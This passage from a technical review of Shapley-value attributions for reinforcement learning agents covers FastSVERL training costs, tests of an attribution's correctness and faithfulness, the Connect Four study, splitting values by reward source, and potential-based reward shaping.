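Nothing in this training makes the outputs add up to the right total, so a final correction divides the shortfall equally among the features:

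$$\phi_i = \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(V(s) - g_s(\emptyset) - \sum_j \hat\phi_j\Bigr)$$

For the key and the lamp, a perfectly trained network would output 5 for each, because each feature alone adds 5. The total should be 5, so the correction subtracts 2.5 from each and gives the exact answer. When the network is imperfect, Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction brings the attributions as a whole closer to the true ones. It can still make a single attribution worse, since errors in the other estimates can shift a feature's correct estimate of 0.

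Behaviour attributions use the same two networks, with action probabilities in place of the critic's output.

### Why outcome attributions cost more

An analyst can compute a prediction attribution using only the critic's outputs on stored states. An outcome attribution depends on the return the agent would get if it acted without some features, which it may never have done.

One approach is to simulate episodes, as Beechey and colleagues did for Minesweeper. Suppose the return has a standard deviation of 5 across episodes. Estimating one coalition's return with a standard error of 0.1 then takes 2,500 episodes, so estimating it for all 65,536 coalitions of 16 features takes about 164 million. Sampling orders needs far fewer episodes. With one episode per coalition and marginal contributions that again have a standard deviation of 2, the variance of each sample is $4 + 25 + 25 = 54$. A standard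 error of 0.1 then takes 5,400 orders, or about 92,000 episodes, and this covers only one state.

FastSVERL instead trains one value function, $V(s \mid s_e, C)$, which takes the explained state $s_e$ and the coalition $C$ as extra inputs. It estimates the return from $s$ when the agent acts on only the features in $C$ at $s_e$ and on complete states elsewhere.

The training data can come from new interaction, with the agent following the partial-information policy whenever it reaches $s_e$. A version that scores actions can instead learn from stored experience, provided the data include what happens after the actions that the partial-information policy would take. For example, a well-trained lander may always fire its engine near the ground, but without its height reading it might sometimes not fire. If the stored data include no such cases, the network's estimate of the resulting return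 is a guess.

When the agent can't return to the state being explained, the coalition's action probabilities and the agent's ordinary action values are enough to calculate the return without $V(s \mid s_e, C)$. In Mastermind, for example, the agent can't return to an earlier state because every guess adds a row to the board. The action values still have to be accurate for actions the agent rarely takes.

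### How accurate the networks were

Beechey and Şimşek tested every stage of an outcome attribution on Mastermind-222, a version with two-letter codes, two possible letters and two guesses. It has 8 features and 53 states, so they could compute the exact answers. The behaviour model, the outcome value function and the final attributions all reached a mean squared error below 0.01.

Errors also passed from one network to the next, so attributions trained on estimated coalition values were less accurate than those trained on exact values. The outcome value function learned faster from stored experience than from new interaction, presumably because the stored experience covered this small game well.

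A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. An episode of Mastermind-222 returns 1, 0 or −2, so eight features share a difference of at most 3 points. An error close to 0.1 could change the order of the smaller attributions.

Prediction and behaviour attributions also had low errors on Mastermind-333, which has 15 features and over 100,000 states. This was about the largest game where computing the exact values was practical.

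### How the cost grows

Beechey and Şimşek studied how much training was needed using Hypercube, a grid with $n$ dimensions and $l$ positions along each, which has $n$ features and $l^n$ states. They counted the training updates needed to reach an error of 0.01. The count grew roughly as a power of the number of states when the number of features was fixed, and extra features made little difference when the number of states was similar.

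FastSVERL avoids going through every coalition, but the number of features still matters because an agent with more features usually has more states to learn about. For example, adding a dimension to a grid with four positions along each side multiplies the number of states by four.

They then trained behaviour models on much larger versions of Mastermind:

| Features | States, at least | Updates, characteristic model | Updates, Shapley model |
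|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The number of updates hardly changed while the number of states grew more than 6,000-fold. This only appears to conflict with the Hypercube result, because the two experiments used different criteria for stopping training. In Hypercube, training continued until the error was small. In the large Mastermind games, the exact answers were unknown, so training continued until the loss stopped falling, which can happen while the attributions are still wrong.

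The final loss doesn't settle the question either. With three or more features, even exact Shapley values usually leave some loss, because no set of attributions can predict every coalition's value by addition. Prediction models for the same games also converged in about a million updates or fewer. The loss of the outcome value function never levelled off, so Beechey and Şimşek trained it for as many updates as the agent.

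They also examined one position in the 36-feature game. The most recent guesses had the largest behaviour attributions, and the unused rows had attributions near zero. They take this as a sign that the agent doesn't need the unused rows and that the method satisfies the nullity axiom. But the last row is empty until the game ends, so its correct attribution is zero under any policy. Its near-zero attribution is therefore a useful check on the networks but not evidence about the agent.

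### Old data and changing agents

An analyst may have only the experience the agent stored during training, much of it from older policies. Beechey and Şimşek use importance sampling, which weights each stored example by $\pi(s,a)/\pi_t(s,a)$, the probability of the recorded action under the final policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. In Mastermind-222, importance sampling gave lower errors than unweighted old data but higher errors than fresh data from the final policy. In a small gridworld, it helped only when they rescaled the weights in each training batch to add up to 1. Without rescaling, the results were worse than with no weights.

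It isn't clear why the weights help. They are meant to correct for older policies having visited different states, but in any given state the weight averages exactly 1 over the actions the older policy might have taken, so in a large dataset the weights leave the mix of states unchanged. Collecting fresh data is safer if the agent can still be run.

FastSVERL can also train alongside the agent. Beechey and Şimşek tried 1, 2, 10 and 50 updates of the explanation networks for each update of the agent. In Mastermind-222, the error of the prediction attributions rose sharply at ratios of 1:1 and 2:1 when the agent was improving quickly. The error stayed fairly low at 10:1 and 50:1, but those ratios require many more updates.

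### Training without a characteristic model

Training the characteristic model takes about as much computation as training the Shapley model, so Beechey and Şimşek also tried a version without it. For each training example, this version draws one random visited state $s'$ that matches $s$ on the coalition, and uses $V(s')$ in place of the coalition's value. A single draw is noisy but correct on average. The noise raises the loss by an amount that doesn't depend on the network's outputs, so the same outputs still minimize it.

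For behaviour attributions in Mastermind-222, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact coalition values. It saved little time for outcome attributions, where training the outcome value function takes most of the time.

The method needs stored states that match $s$ on the coalition's features. In a very large game, the only match for a coalition of many features may be $s$ itself, so every draw returns $V(s)$. A characteristic model can give a better estimate in that case if it has learned from similar states.

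### Choosing features and a method

Grouping features is often the simplest way to reduce the computation. Each group becomes one player, and its features are either all known or all unknown. The 36 features of the largest Mastermind game form six rows, each with four letters and two clues. Treating rows as players cuts the number of coalitions from about 69 billion to 64. The attributions would then show which rows matter but not which letters or clues within them.

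A group's attribution generally differs from the sum of its members' separate attributions. In the parliament example, parties A, B and C each receive 1/3. If A and B merge, they can pass any motion without C, so the merged party receives 1 and C receives 0. Analysts should therefore choose groups before seeing the results. Features that always change together are good candidates for grouping. The key and the lamp, treated as one feature, receive 5 under both marginal and conditional removal.

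Images need grouping or compression, because they contain thousands of pixels and a single pixel means little. Jethani and colleagues divided 224 × 224 pixel images into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, which leaves 196 features. Attributions for patches show which parts of the screen contain important information. Qian and colleagues used 16 learned features for Atari screens, which are few enough for exact calculation but have no readable meaning. Qian and colleagues contrast these features with the inputs of Lunar Lander, such as speed and angle, which a reader can interpret directly.

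Exact matches are rare among continuous states, so Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of which states the agent visits. However, they tested only environments with discrete states, so FastSVERL may be less accurate on a continuous task than it was in Mastermind.

The choice between sampling and training networks depends largely on how many states need explaining. For one state and a fast critic, OddSHAP or KernelSHAP with paired sampling should be enough. In Jethani and colleagues' tests on tabular data, the best sampling methods matched their trained network after a few hundred evaluations per explanation. *ShapleyOG* is a better fit for a few states whose coalition values need slow simulations.

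Training saves time overall when there are many states to explain. Jethani and colleagues' figures imply that, compared with KernelSHAP using the same removal rule, faster explanations made up for the extra training time after about 125 explanations on one image dataset and 720 on another. A reinforcement learning agent can visit that many states in a few episodes, so FastSVERL makes sense for monitoring an agent continuously, while sampling is simpler for investigating a single incident.

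## Testing an attribution before relying on it

Suppose an analyst reports that speed has a prediction attribution of −25 in a lander state, and an engineer concludes that slowing down would raise the state's value. The software may have calculated the −25 incorrectly. The number may be correct for the chosen game but describe poorly how the critic uses speed. It may also describe the critic well without supporting the engineer's conclusion. Each problem needs its own test, and calculation errors are the easiest to find.

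### Checking the calculation

The attributions for a state should add up to the critic's output minus the output with no features known. If that difference is −40 but the attributions total −31, something is wrong. For example, the analyst may have taken the average output from one set of states and filled in missing features from another.

Attributions from sampled orders or from FastSVERL always pass this check, however inaccurate they are individually.

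Conditional removal allows another check, because each feature's prediction attributions should average zero over the states the agent visits. If the attributions for speed average +3 over many thousands of visits, the states being explained probably come from a different policy than the states used for removal.

A dummy feature shows how much noise there is in the attributions. The analyst adds a coin flip to every recorded state but doesn't pass it to the critic, so its correct attribution is zero under both marginal and conditional removal. If its estimated attribution is 1.5, a real feature's attribution of 1.2 can't be distinguished from noise. The dummy should have only a few possible values. A random decimal would be different in every state, so under conditional removal with exact matching it would identify the state and receive a nonzero attribution.

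Repeating the calculation with new random seeds shows whether a ranking is stable. If speed's attribution ranges from −27 to −23 over ten runs and tilt's from −16 to −14, speed's is clearly larger in magnitude. When trained networks estimate the attributions, the analyst has to retrain them for each run, because otherwise every run repeats the same errors.

None of these tests would detect swapped labels on two features. Beechey and colleagues swapped two labels in their 2023 analysis of Taxi. In a state where the taxi still had to collect its passenger, they reported a low outcome attribution for the taxi's $x$ coordinate and a higher one for $y$. They explained that a taxi that knows only its column might be in the row where it would normally pick up the passenger, so it might try a pick-up in the wrong place and incur a further 10-point penalty. Knowing $y$ removes this risk.

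In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the contributions of $x$ and $y$. The corrected attribution was larger for $x$. They say the original explanation was not entirely wrong, but considered only some of the coalitions. Taxi has four features, so $y$ can join eight coalitions, and the explanation about the pick-up described what happens when $y$ joins $x$. With eight coalitions to choose from, it is easy to find one that seems to explain almost any result.

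A test with a known answer would probably have caught the swap. For prediction attributions, the analyst can replace the critic with a function that returns $x$. Under marginal removal, $x$ should receive its own value minus its average, and every other feature should receive zero. For outcome attributions, the analyst can use a small task in which only $x$ affects the right action.

### Checking that the number describes the critic

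Correctly calculated attributions may still give little information about the critic. A good first test is to recalculate them with a second rule for removing features. A large difference between marginal and conditional attributions shows that the result depends on how the features are related or on the critic's output for unusual inputs.

The analyst can replace the critic's learned weights with random ones and repeat the calculation. The random critic's outputs may have a different scale, so the comparison should use each feature's share of the total. If the shares hardly change, they don't reflect what the critic learned. For example, this happens under conditional removal when each feature value occurs in only one state.

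Adebayo and colleagues used a test of this kind on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They found that randomising a large part of the network made little difference to the pictures produced by some popular methods, including guided backpropagation.

Retraining the critic from a new random start tests whether the attributions describe the task or just one network. In the key-and-lamp example, one critic might use only the key and another only the lamp, although both give every visited state the same value. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly related, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here, a faithful ranking puts the key first for one critic and the lamp first for the other, a stable ranking is the same for both critics, and a complete ranking must put one of the two features first.

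An analyst therefore has to give up one of the three. To describe one critic, it makes sense to give up stability and report that the ranking may change after retraining. To describe the task, it is better to average over several critics and treat closely related features as tied.

### Credit for features that can't change the output

Huang and Marques-Silva argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that even exact Shapley values can misrepresent a model. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values are enough to guarantee the model's output. They prove that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value, and that a relevant one can have a Shapley value of zero.

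A made-up critic with two features shows both problems at once. All four states are equally common:

| | Sunny | Raining |
|---|---|---|
| In the shelter | 10 | 10 |
| Outside | 12 | 4 |

An agent is in the shelter on a sunny day. Being in the shelter guarantees a value of 10, so the weather is irrelevant. But the average value is 9 when neither feature is known, 10 when only the shelter is known, and 11 when only the sunshine is known. Adding the shelter raises this average by 1 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes second, so the shelter's attribution is 0. Adding the sunshine raises the average by 2 if it comes first and leaves it unchanged if it comes second, so the sunshine's attribution is 1.

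Changing from conditional to marginal removal makes no difference here, because the features are independent. The result also doesn't violate the nullity axiom, because learning that it is sunny raises the expected value when the agent's location is unknown.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that the fault lies in the characteristic function, not in Shapley's formula. They propose new functions that avoid all the known problem cases, and a change to the SHAP software that barely affects its speed. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a function inspired by voting games, where a group of parties can either pass a motion or not. A coalition of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the example, the shelter then receives 1 and the sunshine 0.

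The corrected scores better identify what guarantees the value of 10. But they no longer divide up the difference between 10 and the average of 9, so they can't show what makes the state better than average. They also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the value.

Critics present a further difficulty because their outputs are rarely exactly equal. Létoffé and colleagues let the analyst treat outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 2, sunshine alone also guarantees a value close enough to 10, so the shelter and the sunshine would receive ½ each. The guarantee also has to hold for every combination of feature values, including those the agent never encounters.

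The objection is therefore convincing against reading a Shapley value as a measure of what the output depends on in this particular state, but it doesn't show that the ordinary values divide the output's difference from the average incorrectly.

### A test in Connect Four

Researchers rarely know which features an agent relied on. Wäldchen and colleagues wanted a case where they could make a good guess, so they trained agents to play Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to line up four of their own.

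The network received three grids, which marked the first player's pieces, the second player's pieces and the empty squares. During training, Wäldchen and colleagues hid the colours of randomly chosen pieces by setting their entries in the first two grids to zero. The third grid still showed which squares were occupied, so the agent could always find a legal move.

One agent saw every colour during training. For another, the hidden share varied from turn to turn between none and half of the pieces, and for a third it varied between none and all. Each agent then played 1,000 games at each of three levels against a tree search, a program that chooses its moves by simulating many possible games. The researchers also checked how often each agent's preferred move matched the one played in a 41-move game between two perfect players:

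| Colours hidden in training | Win rate, 500 simulations | Win rate, 1,000 simulations | Win rate, 2,000 simulations | Matching moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.972 | 0.936 | 0.91 | 39 |
| Up to half | 0.793 | 0.66 | 0.497 | 39 |
| Up to all | 0.684 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 29 |

Training with hidden colours made the agents weaker, but Wäldchen and colleagues still couldn't beat the one trained with half the colours hidden. That agent played steadily worse as they hid more colours, which suggests that it used the colours it could see.

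The study then explained the probability of the agent's chosen move. It left out the network's value output because that output matters only during training, so the study tests attributions of behaviour and gives only indirect evidence about attributions of value.

The attributions for the half-hidden agent are called partial Shapley values. They count a piece's contribution only in orders where at least half of the pieces come before it, so the network never receives a board with more colours missing than its boards had in training. Each explanation used about 26,500 sampled orders, enough to keep the error of an attribution below 0.01 with 99% probability.

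The comparison with a known answer used 500 boards on which the agent's confidence in a winning move was at least 90%. It treated the three pieces that the move would complete into a line of four as the correct explanation. On at least 75% of the boards, at least two of these pieces were among the three with the largest partial Shapley values. Several faster methods did much better, including DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in each input.

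Wäldchen and colleagues also ran a tournament between explanation methods. On each turn, a method explained the move that the half-hidden agent would make if it saw the whole board. The agent then chose its move after seeing the colours of only the half of the pieces that the method ranked highest. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games.

DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation tied for best with a method that searches directly for a small set of colours that preserves the agent's move. The plain gradient and two related methods performed worse, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, performed worst. The comparison did not include sampled Shapley values.

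A single good score, such as winning the tournament, is not strong evidence that a method finds the agent's reasons. The search method did as well as the other two leaders in the tournament, but it was worse than partial Shapley values at finding the winning pieces. It often chose pieces that suggested the right move for a different reason. Guided backpropagation did well on both tests, yet it is one of the methods whose attributions changed little when Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image classifier.

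### What the agents failed to learn

The agent trained with up to all colours hidden produced worse attributions, even though its training on boards with any number of colours missing should have made it the best one for computing ordinary Shapley values. When more than half of the colours were missing, it chose moves essentially at random on many boards.

Wäldchen and colleagues blame the training objective. The agent learned to choose good moves, but with almost no colours visible there may be no clearly good move. Ideally, it would then give all moves similar probabilities, but the training bonus for spreading the probabilities out was too small to produce this. Shapley values calculated from such outputs therefore partly divide noise among the features.

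The study suggests training the agent to predict values instead, for example with Q-learning. Even when almost none of the state is visible, the agent can still make a sensible prediction, such as a 50% chance of winning. This is encouraging for attributions of predictions, although the study didn't test the idea.

Beechey and colleagues object to limiting how many features can be hidden, because a feature's importance may appear only when enough other features are missing, and Shapley values are supposed to cover every coalition. They conclude that a method with this limit doesn't satisfy the Shapley axioms.

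For example, under conditional removal, knowing either the key or the lamp raises the estimate from 5 to 10, and adding the other changes nothing. If contributions count only when at least half of the features are already known, each feature's contribution counts only when it is added second. Both features then receive 0, even though together they raise the estimate by 5.

Wäldchen and colleagues had already shown that partial Shapley values keep symmetry, linearity and nullity but lose efficiency, so the values need not add up to the difference between the network's output with all features and its output with none. They can also miss features that duplicate each other. Including every coalition would not have helped in this case, because the network's outputs for the extra coalitions were unreliable.

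### What an attribution can't tell about nearby states

The engineer who wants to slow the lander down is asking how the critic's output would change if the speed were a little lower. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that one can't, in general, infer such changes from Shapley values.

A feature can have the same attribution in two critics even if a small change in it would move their outputs in opposite directions. Suppose speed is each critic's only input, so its attribution is the whole difference between the output at the present speed and the average output. If both critics return 20 at the present speed and 60 on average, the attribution is −40 for both. But if, near the present speed, the first critic's output falls as speed increases and the second's rises, slowing down slightly would raise the first critic's output and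 lower the second's.

Conversely, changing the critic's outputs at distant speeds changes the average, and so the attribution, without affecting how the critic behaves near the present speed. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this argument to models with many features, assuming that the model can represent fairly simple bent lines, as ordinary neural networks can.

They state the result in terms of tests. Suppose someone uses attributions to decide whether a critic's output rises or falls with speed near the present state. The test's sensitivity is its lowest chance of a correct answer over all the critics whose output falls, and its specificity is the lowest chance over all those whose output rises. For any test that uses only the attribution,

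$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no such test can be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem uses a version of linearity that gives no credit to features the critic doesn't use, so it doesn't formally cover conditional removal when features are related. The same construction still works in that case, because changing the critic's outputs at distant speeds also changes the conditional averages.

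Trained networks may avoid this worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks trained on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting these results on almost all of the tasks. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

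These results show that the engineer's conclusion needs separate evidence, even if −25 is exactly right. SHAP measures how far an output is from the average, while the tests examined small changes, so the results don't show that SHAP miscalculates anything.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on changed inputs. Suppose we want to know whether a 5% change in one feature can change the output by at least 1%, and the output can't change faster than the input. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect with a probability of about 92% and would never report one that didn't exist. For ten features changed together, they estimate that the test would need roughly 20,000 trials, which a critic is also fast enough to run.

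### Changing the feature in the environment

Running the critic at a lower speed shows only what the critic would predict. To find out what would happen to the agent, the engineer has to change the speed in the simulator:

1. Write down the expected result, such as "at half the speed, the return will be higher".
2. Reset the simulator to the original state and run the agent many times.
3. Do the same from a state that differs only in speed, after checking that this state is physically possible.
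4. Compare the change in the average return with the change in the critic's output.

If the return has a standard deviation of 5, running 100 episodes from each state gives the difference in mean return a standard error of about 0.7. If both the mean return and the critic's output rise by 10, the conclusion holds for this change in speed. If only the critic's output rises, the attribution may describe the critic correctly, but the critic predicts the return incorrectly.

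Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) argued for experiments of this kind in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They reviewed how researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a screen that most affect an agent's output, and found that the explanations drawn from them were often subjective and impossible to test. They then tested some claims about Atari agents by changing the games themselves, and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behaviour. The same advice applies to Shapley values, which a user also has to interpret.

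Sometimes a second kind of attribution can provide the test. In Minesweeper, Beechey and colleagues suspected that some mined squares had negative outcome attributions because seeing them unopened made the agent more likely to open them. Behaviour attributions showed this effect in both of the positions they examined.

But in the first position, one of the mined squares did not have a negative outcome attribution. Seeing this square unopened also made the agent more likely to open a different square, which was the best move, and this effect was much larger. The hypothesized effect was real, but it did not determine the sign of the outcome attribution by itself. Opening the suspected squares in a simulator would not have revealed this, so here the second attribution was the more useful test.

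### Benchmarks and studies with people

Benchmarks let researchers compare explanation methods under the same conditions. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong and colleagues, 2024) provides reinforcement learning environments, methods that score state features, and measures of how faithful and stable the scores are. A common way to measure faithfulness is to hide or alter the highest-scoring features and see how much the agent's output changes.

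Such measures can give a high score to an explanation that doesn't show what the model used. Wäldchen and colleagues describe methods that searched a photograph of a bird for the few pixels that best preserved the classifier's answer when the other pixels were random. The best-scoring selections formed the outline of a bird's head that wasn't in the photograph, and they scored well because the classifier responded to that outline. Benchmarks for state features can have the same problem if they create impossible states.

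Studies with people measure whether an explanation helps its readers, but they can't easily show whether it is correct. As Wäldchen and colleagues point out, if an explanation seems strange, participants can't tell whether the method is at fault or the network really reasons strangely. An explanation that sounds sensible can also be wrong, as the swapped coordinates in Taxi show. In a better study, participants would predict the agent's next action, and researchers would compare those predictions with what it does.

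*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations given to 124 people as they watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some participants saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, some saw both and some saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. Saliency maps are not Shapley values, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that people may need to know about the expected rewards as well as the features.

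## Using attributions to ask which reward a value comes from

Prediction attributions show how features move the critic's estimate, and outcome attributions show what the agent loses when it can't see those features. Neither shows which reward a value comes from, as a small example can prove.

### Two worlds with the same attributions

The agent with the key and the lamp now has a single action, which ends the episode. Half of its episodes start with the key in hand and the lamp on, and the other half start without the key and with the lamp off. In one world, the action opens a chest that gives a reward of 10 if the agent holds the key. In the other world, the chest is empty, and the agent gets a reward of 10 for holding the key when the episode ends.

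In both worlds the critic returns 10 with the key and 0 without it, and the policy is the same because there is only one action. The prediction attributions are therefore the same. Under marginal removal they are 5 for the key and 0 for the lamp, and under conditional removal they are 2.5 for each. The outcome attributions are all zero because hiding a feature can't change what the agent does.

All 10 points come from the chest in the first world and from the key in the second. If a designer removed the chest's reward, the value would fall to 0 in the first world and stay at 10 in the second. A better attribution method couldn't tell the two worlds apart, because the agent's observations, actions and total rewards are identical in both. Telling them apart requires a record of which source gave the reward.

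Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove a related result, that a trained value function alone may not be enough to show which future the agent expects. In their example, two routes lead from the starting state to a reward of 2, so the starting state has a value of 2 whichever route the agent takes. Their proof relies on this tie between two optimal routes, so someone who also knew the policy could find the route by running the agent. In the key worlds, running the agent would not help, because it does the same thing in both.

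*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) studies this kind of ambiguity more generally, cataloguing the changes to a reward function that leave various quantities computed from it unchanged. The key worlds are an extreme case because both have the same total reward function.

SVERL assumes nothing about how the reward divides into parts, which Beechey and colleagues consider a strength. This lets the method work on any agent, but it also means that SVERL alone can't show which part of the reward a value comes from.

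### Splitting a prediction attribution by source

The missing information can come from component critics, one for each reward source. Write $\phi_i[f]$ for the prediction attribution of feature $i$ when the function $f$ takes the critic's place. If the critic is a weighted sum of component critics, $V = \sum_k w_k V_k$, the linearity axiom gives

$$\phi_i[V] = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_i[V_k].$$

A feature's attribution is therefore the weighted sum of its attributions for the separate sources, provided the removal rule and the reference states are the same for every source. This follows from Shapley's original axiom, which covers any weighted sum of games. Beechey and colleagues state linearity for combinations of policies.

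This is enough to answer the question about the spacecraft that opened the discussion of provenance. Suppose its present state has a value of 20 and the average is 60, and that speed receives −25 and tilt −15. With made-up component critics, the split might look like this:

| | Landing | Crashing | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in this state | 60 | −35 | −5 | 20 |
| Average value | 80 | −10 | −10 | 60 |
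| Attribution to speed | −12 | −18 | +5 | −25 |
| Attribution to tilt | −8 | −7 | 0 | −15 |

The speed lowers the value mainly by raising the risk of a crash and reducing the chance of landing. It slightly offsets this by raising the part of the value that comes from fuel, perhaps because a fast descent leaves little time to burn it. Without splitting the attribution by reward, a user could easily have guessed that the low value came from heavy fuel use.

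The top row shows how much of the value comes from each reward. The attributions show only how each component differs from its average. For example, fuel contributes −5 to the value in this state, but its attributions add up to +5 because its average contribution is −10.

When a weight changes, the attributions are as easy to update as the values. If the designer halves the crash penalty and the policy stays the same, the designer can compute the new attribution to speed as −12 − 9 + 5 = −16 without recalculating Shapley values.

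Splitting the attributions by reward source adds little work when component critics are available, because the coalitions and matching states are the same for every source. The analyst finds them once and averages each component's output over them.

### Rewards that depend on seeing a feature

We can also derive that outcome attributions split in the same way. The agent acts on the same partial information whichever reward the analyst measures, so the return for each coalition is a weighted sum of the returns from the separate sources. Shapley values are linear in these returns, so each feature's outcome attribution is the same weighted sum of its attributions for the separate sources.

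To see how the two kinds of attribution differ, suppose the agent can either open the chest or leave, and either choice ends the episode. The agent gets a reward of 4 for holding the key at the end and another 6 for opening the chest with the key. It opens the chest only when it sees that it has the key. The values are again 10 with the key and 0 without it.

In the state with the key, the return is 4 plus 6 times the probability that the agent opens the chest. If the agent can see the key, this probability is 1 and the return is 10. If the key is hidden, marginal removal averages the policy over visited states, half of which have no key, so the probability is 0.5 and the return is 7. The lamp has no effect. The key's attributions are:

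| | From holding the key | From the chest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Outcome | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Under conditional removal, the key and the lamp would share each of these amounts equally.

No matter what it does, the agent receives the 4 points for holding the key, so those points contribute nothing to the outcome attribution. It has to act to collect the 6 points from the chest, and it acts correctly because it sees the key. Outcome attributions thus reflect the rewards that the agent collects only by acting on a feature.

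The chest contributes 3 to both attributions only by coincidence. Trying to open it carries no penalty, so the agent could try in every episode. The chest would still give a reward only when the agent had the key, so the prediction attributions would not change. But the agent would no longer need to see the key, so the outcome attribution would be zero for both sources.

Rachum and colleagues note that, in the outcome game generally, a feature can be deeply embedded in the environment's dynamics and still receive no credit, because the game measures only how useful the feature is for making good decisions. A user who takes a zero outcome attribution to mean that no reward depends on the feature would be wrong about the key.

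Hiding the key from the agent is also different from removing it from the environment. If the key were removed, the return would fall to 0, a loss of 4 points from one source and 6 from the other. To measure this loss, the analyst has to restart the simulator without the key and record the reward from each source.

The earlier formula linking outcome attributions to behaviour attributions also splits by source. Under the same conditions, the outcome attribution for source $k$ is

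$$\sum_a q_k^\pi(s,a)\,\phi_i(\tilde\pi_s^a),$$

where $q_k^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from source $k$ after action $a$, and $\phi_i(\tilde\pi_s^a)$ is the feature's behaviour attribution for that action. In the example, seeing the key adds 0.5 to the probability of opening the chest and subtracts 0.5 from the probability of leaving. The chest pays 6 after the first action and 0 after the second, so its share is 3. Holding the key pays 4 after either action, so its share is 0.

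### Obtaining the component values

All of these splits need rewards labelled by source. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the designer can split the reward into meaningful terms before the agent starts learning. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes an architecture by Van Seijen and colleagues that learns a separate Q-function for each reward component. A component typically depends on only some of the features, which makes its Q-function easier to learn.

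In Q-learning, component critics describe the agent's full policy only if every component uses the action that is best for the total reward when it looks ahead:

$$Q_k(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q_k(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\bigl(R^k_{t+1} + \gamma\,Q_k(S_{t+1},A^*) - Q_k(S_t,A_t)\bigr)$$

Here $R^k$ is the reward from source $k$ and $A^*$ is the action with the highest total Q-value in the next state. Suppose the agent can reach either a chest with a reward of 6 or a gem with a reward of 5, but not both. If each component used its own best action instead of $A^*$, the components would predict 6 and 5, for a total of 11. The agent will collect 6 from the chest and nothing from the gem.

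If the policy is fixed, an analyst can also split the reward after training by running the policy, logging the reward from each source and training component critics on the log. These critics estimate how much of the policy's return comes from each source. They can't show what the original critic learned, because that critic was never given the reward broken down by source.

Yau and colleagues propose a more flexible record, a belief map trained alongside the Q-function. It stores the expected number of times the agent will take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The belief map learns from the same experience as the Q-function and uses a matching update. If the reward depends only on the state and action, multiplying each expected count by its reward and summing gives the Q-value exactly.

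Multiplying a belief map's expected visits by one source's rewards at a time also shows how much of a value comes from that source. Suppose the map gives expected counts of 0.6 landings worth 100 each, 0.35 crashes worth −100 each and 5 engine burns worth −1 each. The component values are then 60, −35 and −5, as in the table above. The designer can choose the sources after training, because the map doesn't depend on how the reward is divided.

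The belief map matches the Q-function exactly only when both are tables that start at zero. With neural networks, both contain approximation errors and may disagree. A map over all states and actions is also very large unless the analyst groups similar states, and grouping would blur any differences in reward within a group.

Under conditional removal, there is a way to split attributions without any component critics. Let $G_t^k$ be the discounted sum of source $k$'s payments from step $t$ onwards. Averaging over visits that match the known features gives

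$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[G_t^k \mid S_C = s_C\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[v_k^\pi(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr].$$

A value function is an expected return, so the analyst can average the recorded rewards that followed the matching visits. Matching visits may be scarce, but restarting the simulator in $s$ can supply the missing data for the full coalition. Marginal removal doesn't allow this averaging, because it needs values for combinations of features that may never occur.

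### The effect of reward shaping

Designers often add rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, a practice known as reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, each state has a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the agent receives an extra reward for moving to a state with a higher one:

$$R'_{t+1} = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that this addition preserves the optimal policy, and that any other kind may lead to a suboptimal one unless one knows more about the environment. Slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for tasks without discounting, where the extra rewards around any closed loop add up to zero, so the agent gains no extra reward by going in circles.

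The effect on attributions follows from adding up the shaped rewards. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the first remains:

$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(S_t)$$

This derivation requires several conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state, and the shaping uses the same discount factor as the return.
- Terminal states have a potential of zero.
- If episodes can go on forever, the discount factor is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Without discounting, episodes must end under every policy in the calculation, including those that act on partial information.
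- The agent follows the same policy before and after the change.

Under these conditions, outcome attributions stay exactly the same. Every coalition's return from $s$ falls by the same constant, $\Phi(s)$, so the differences between coalitions don't change. The attributions also stay the same if the agent acts on partial information in every state, as in the global outcome game.

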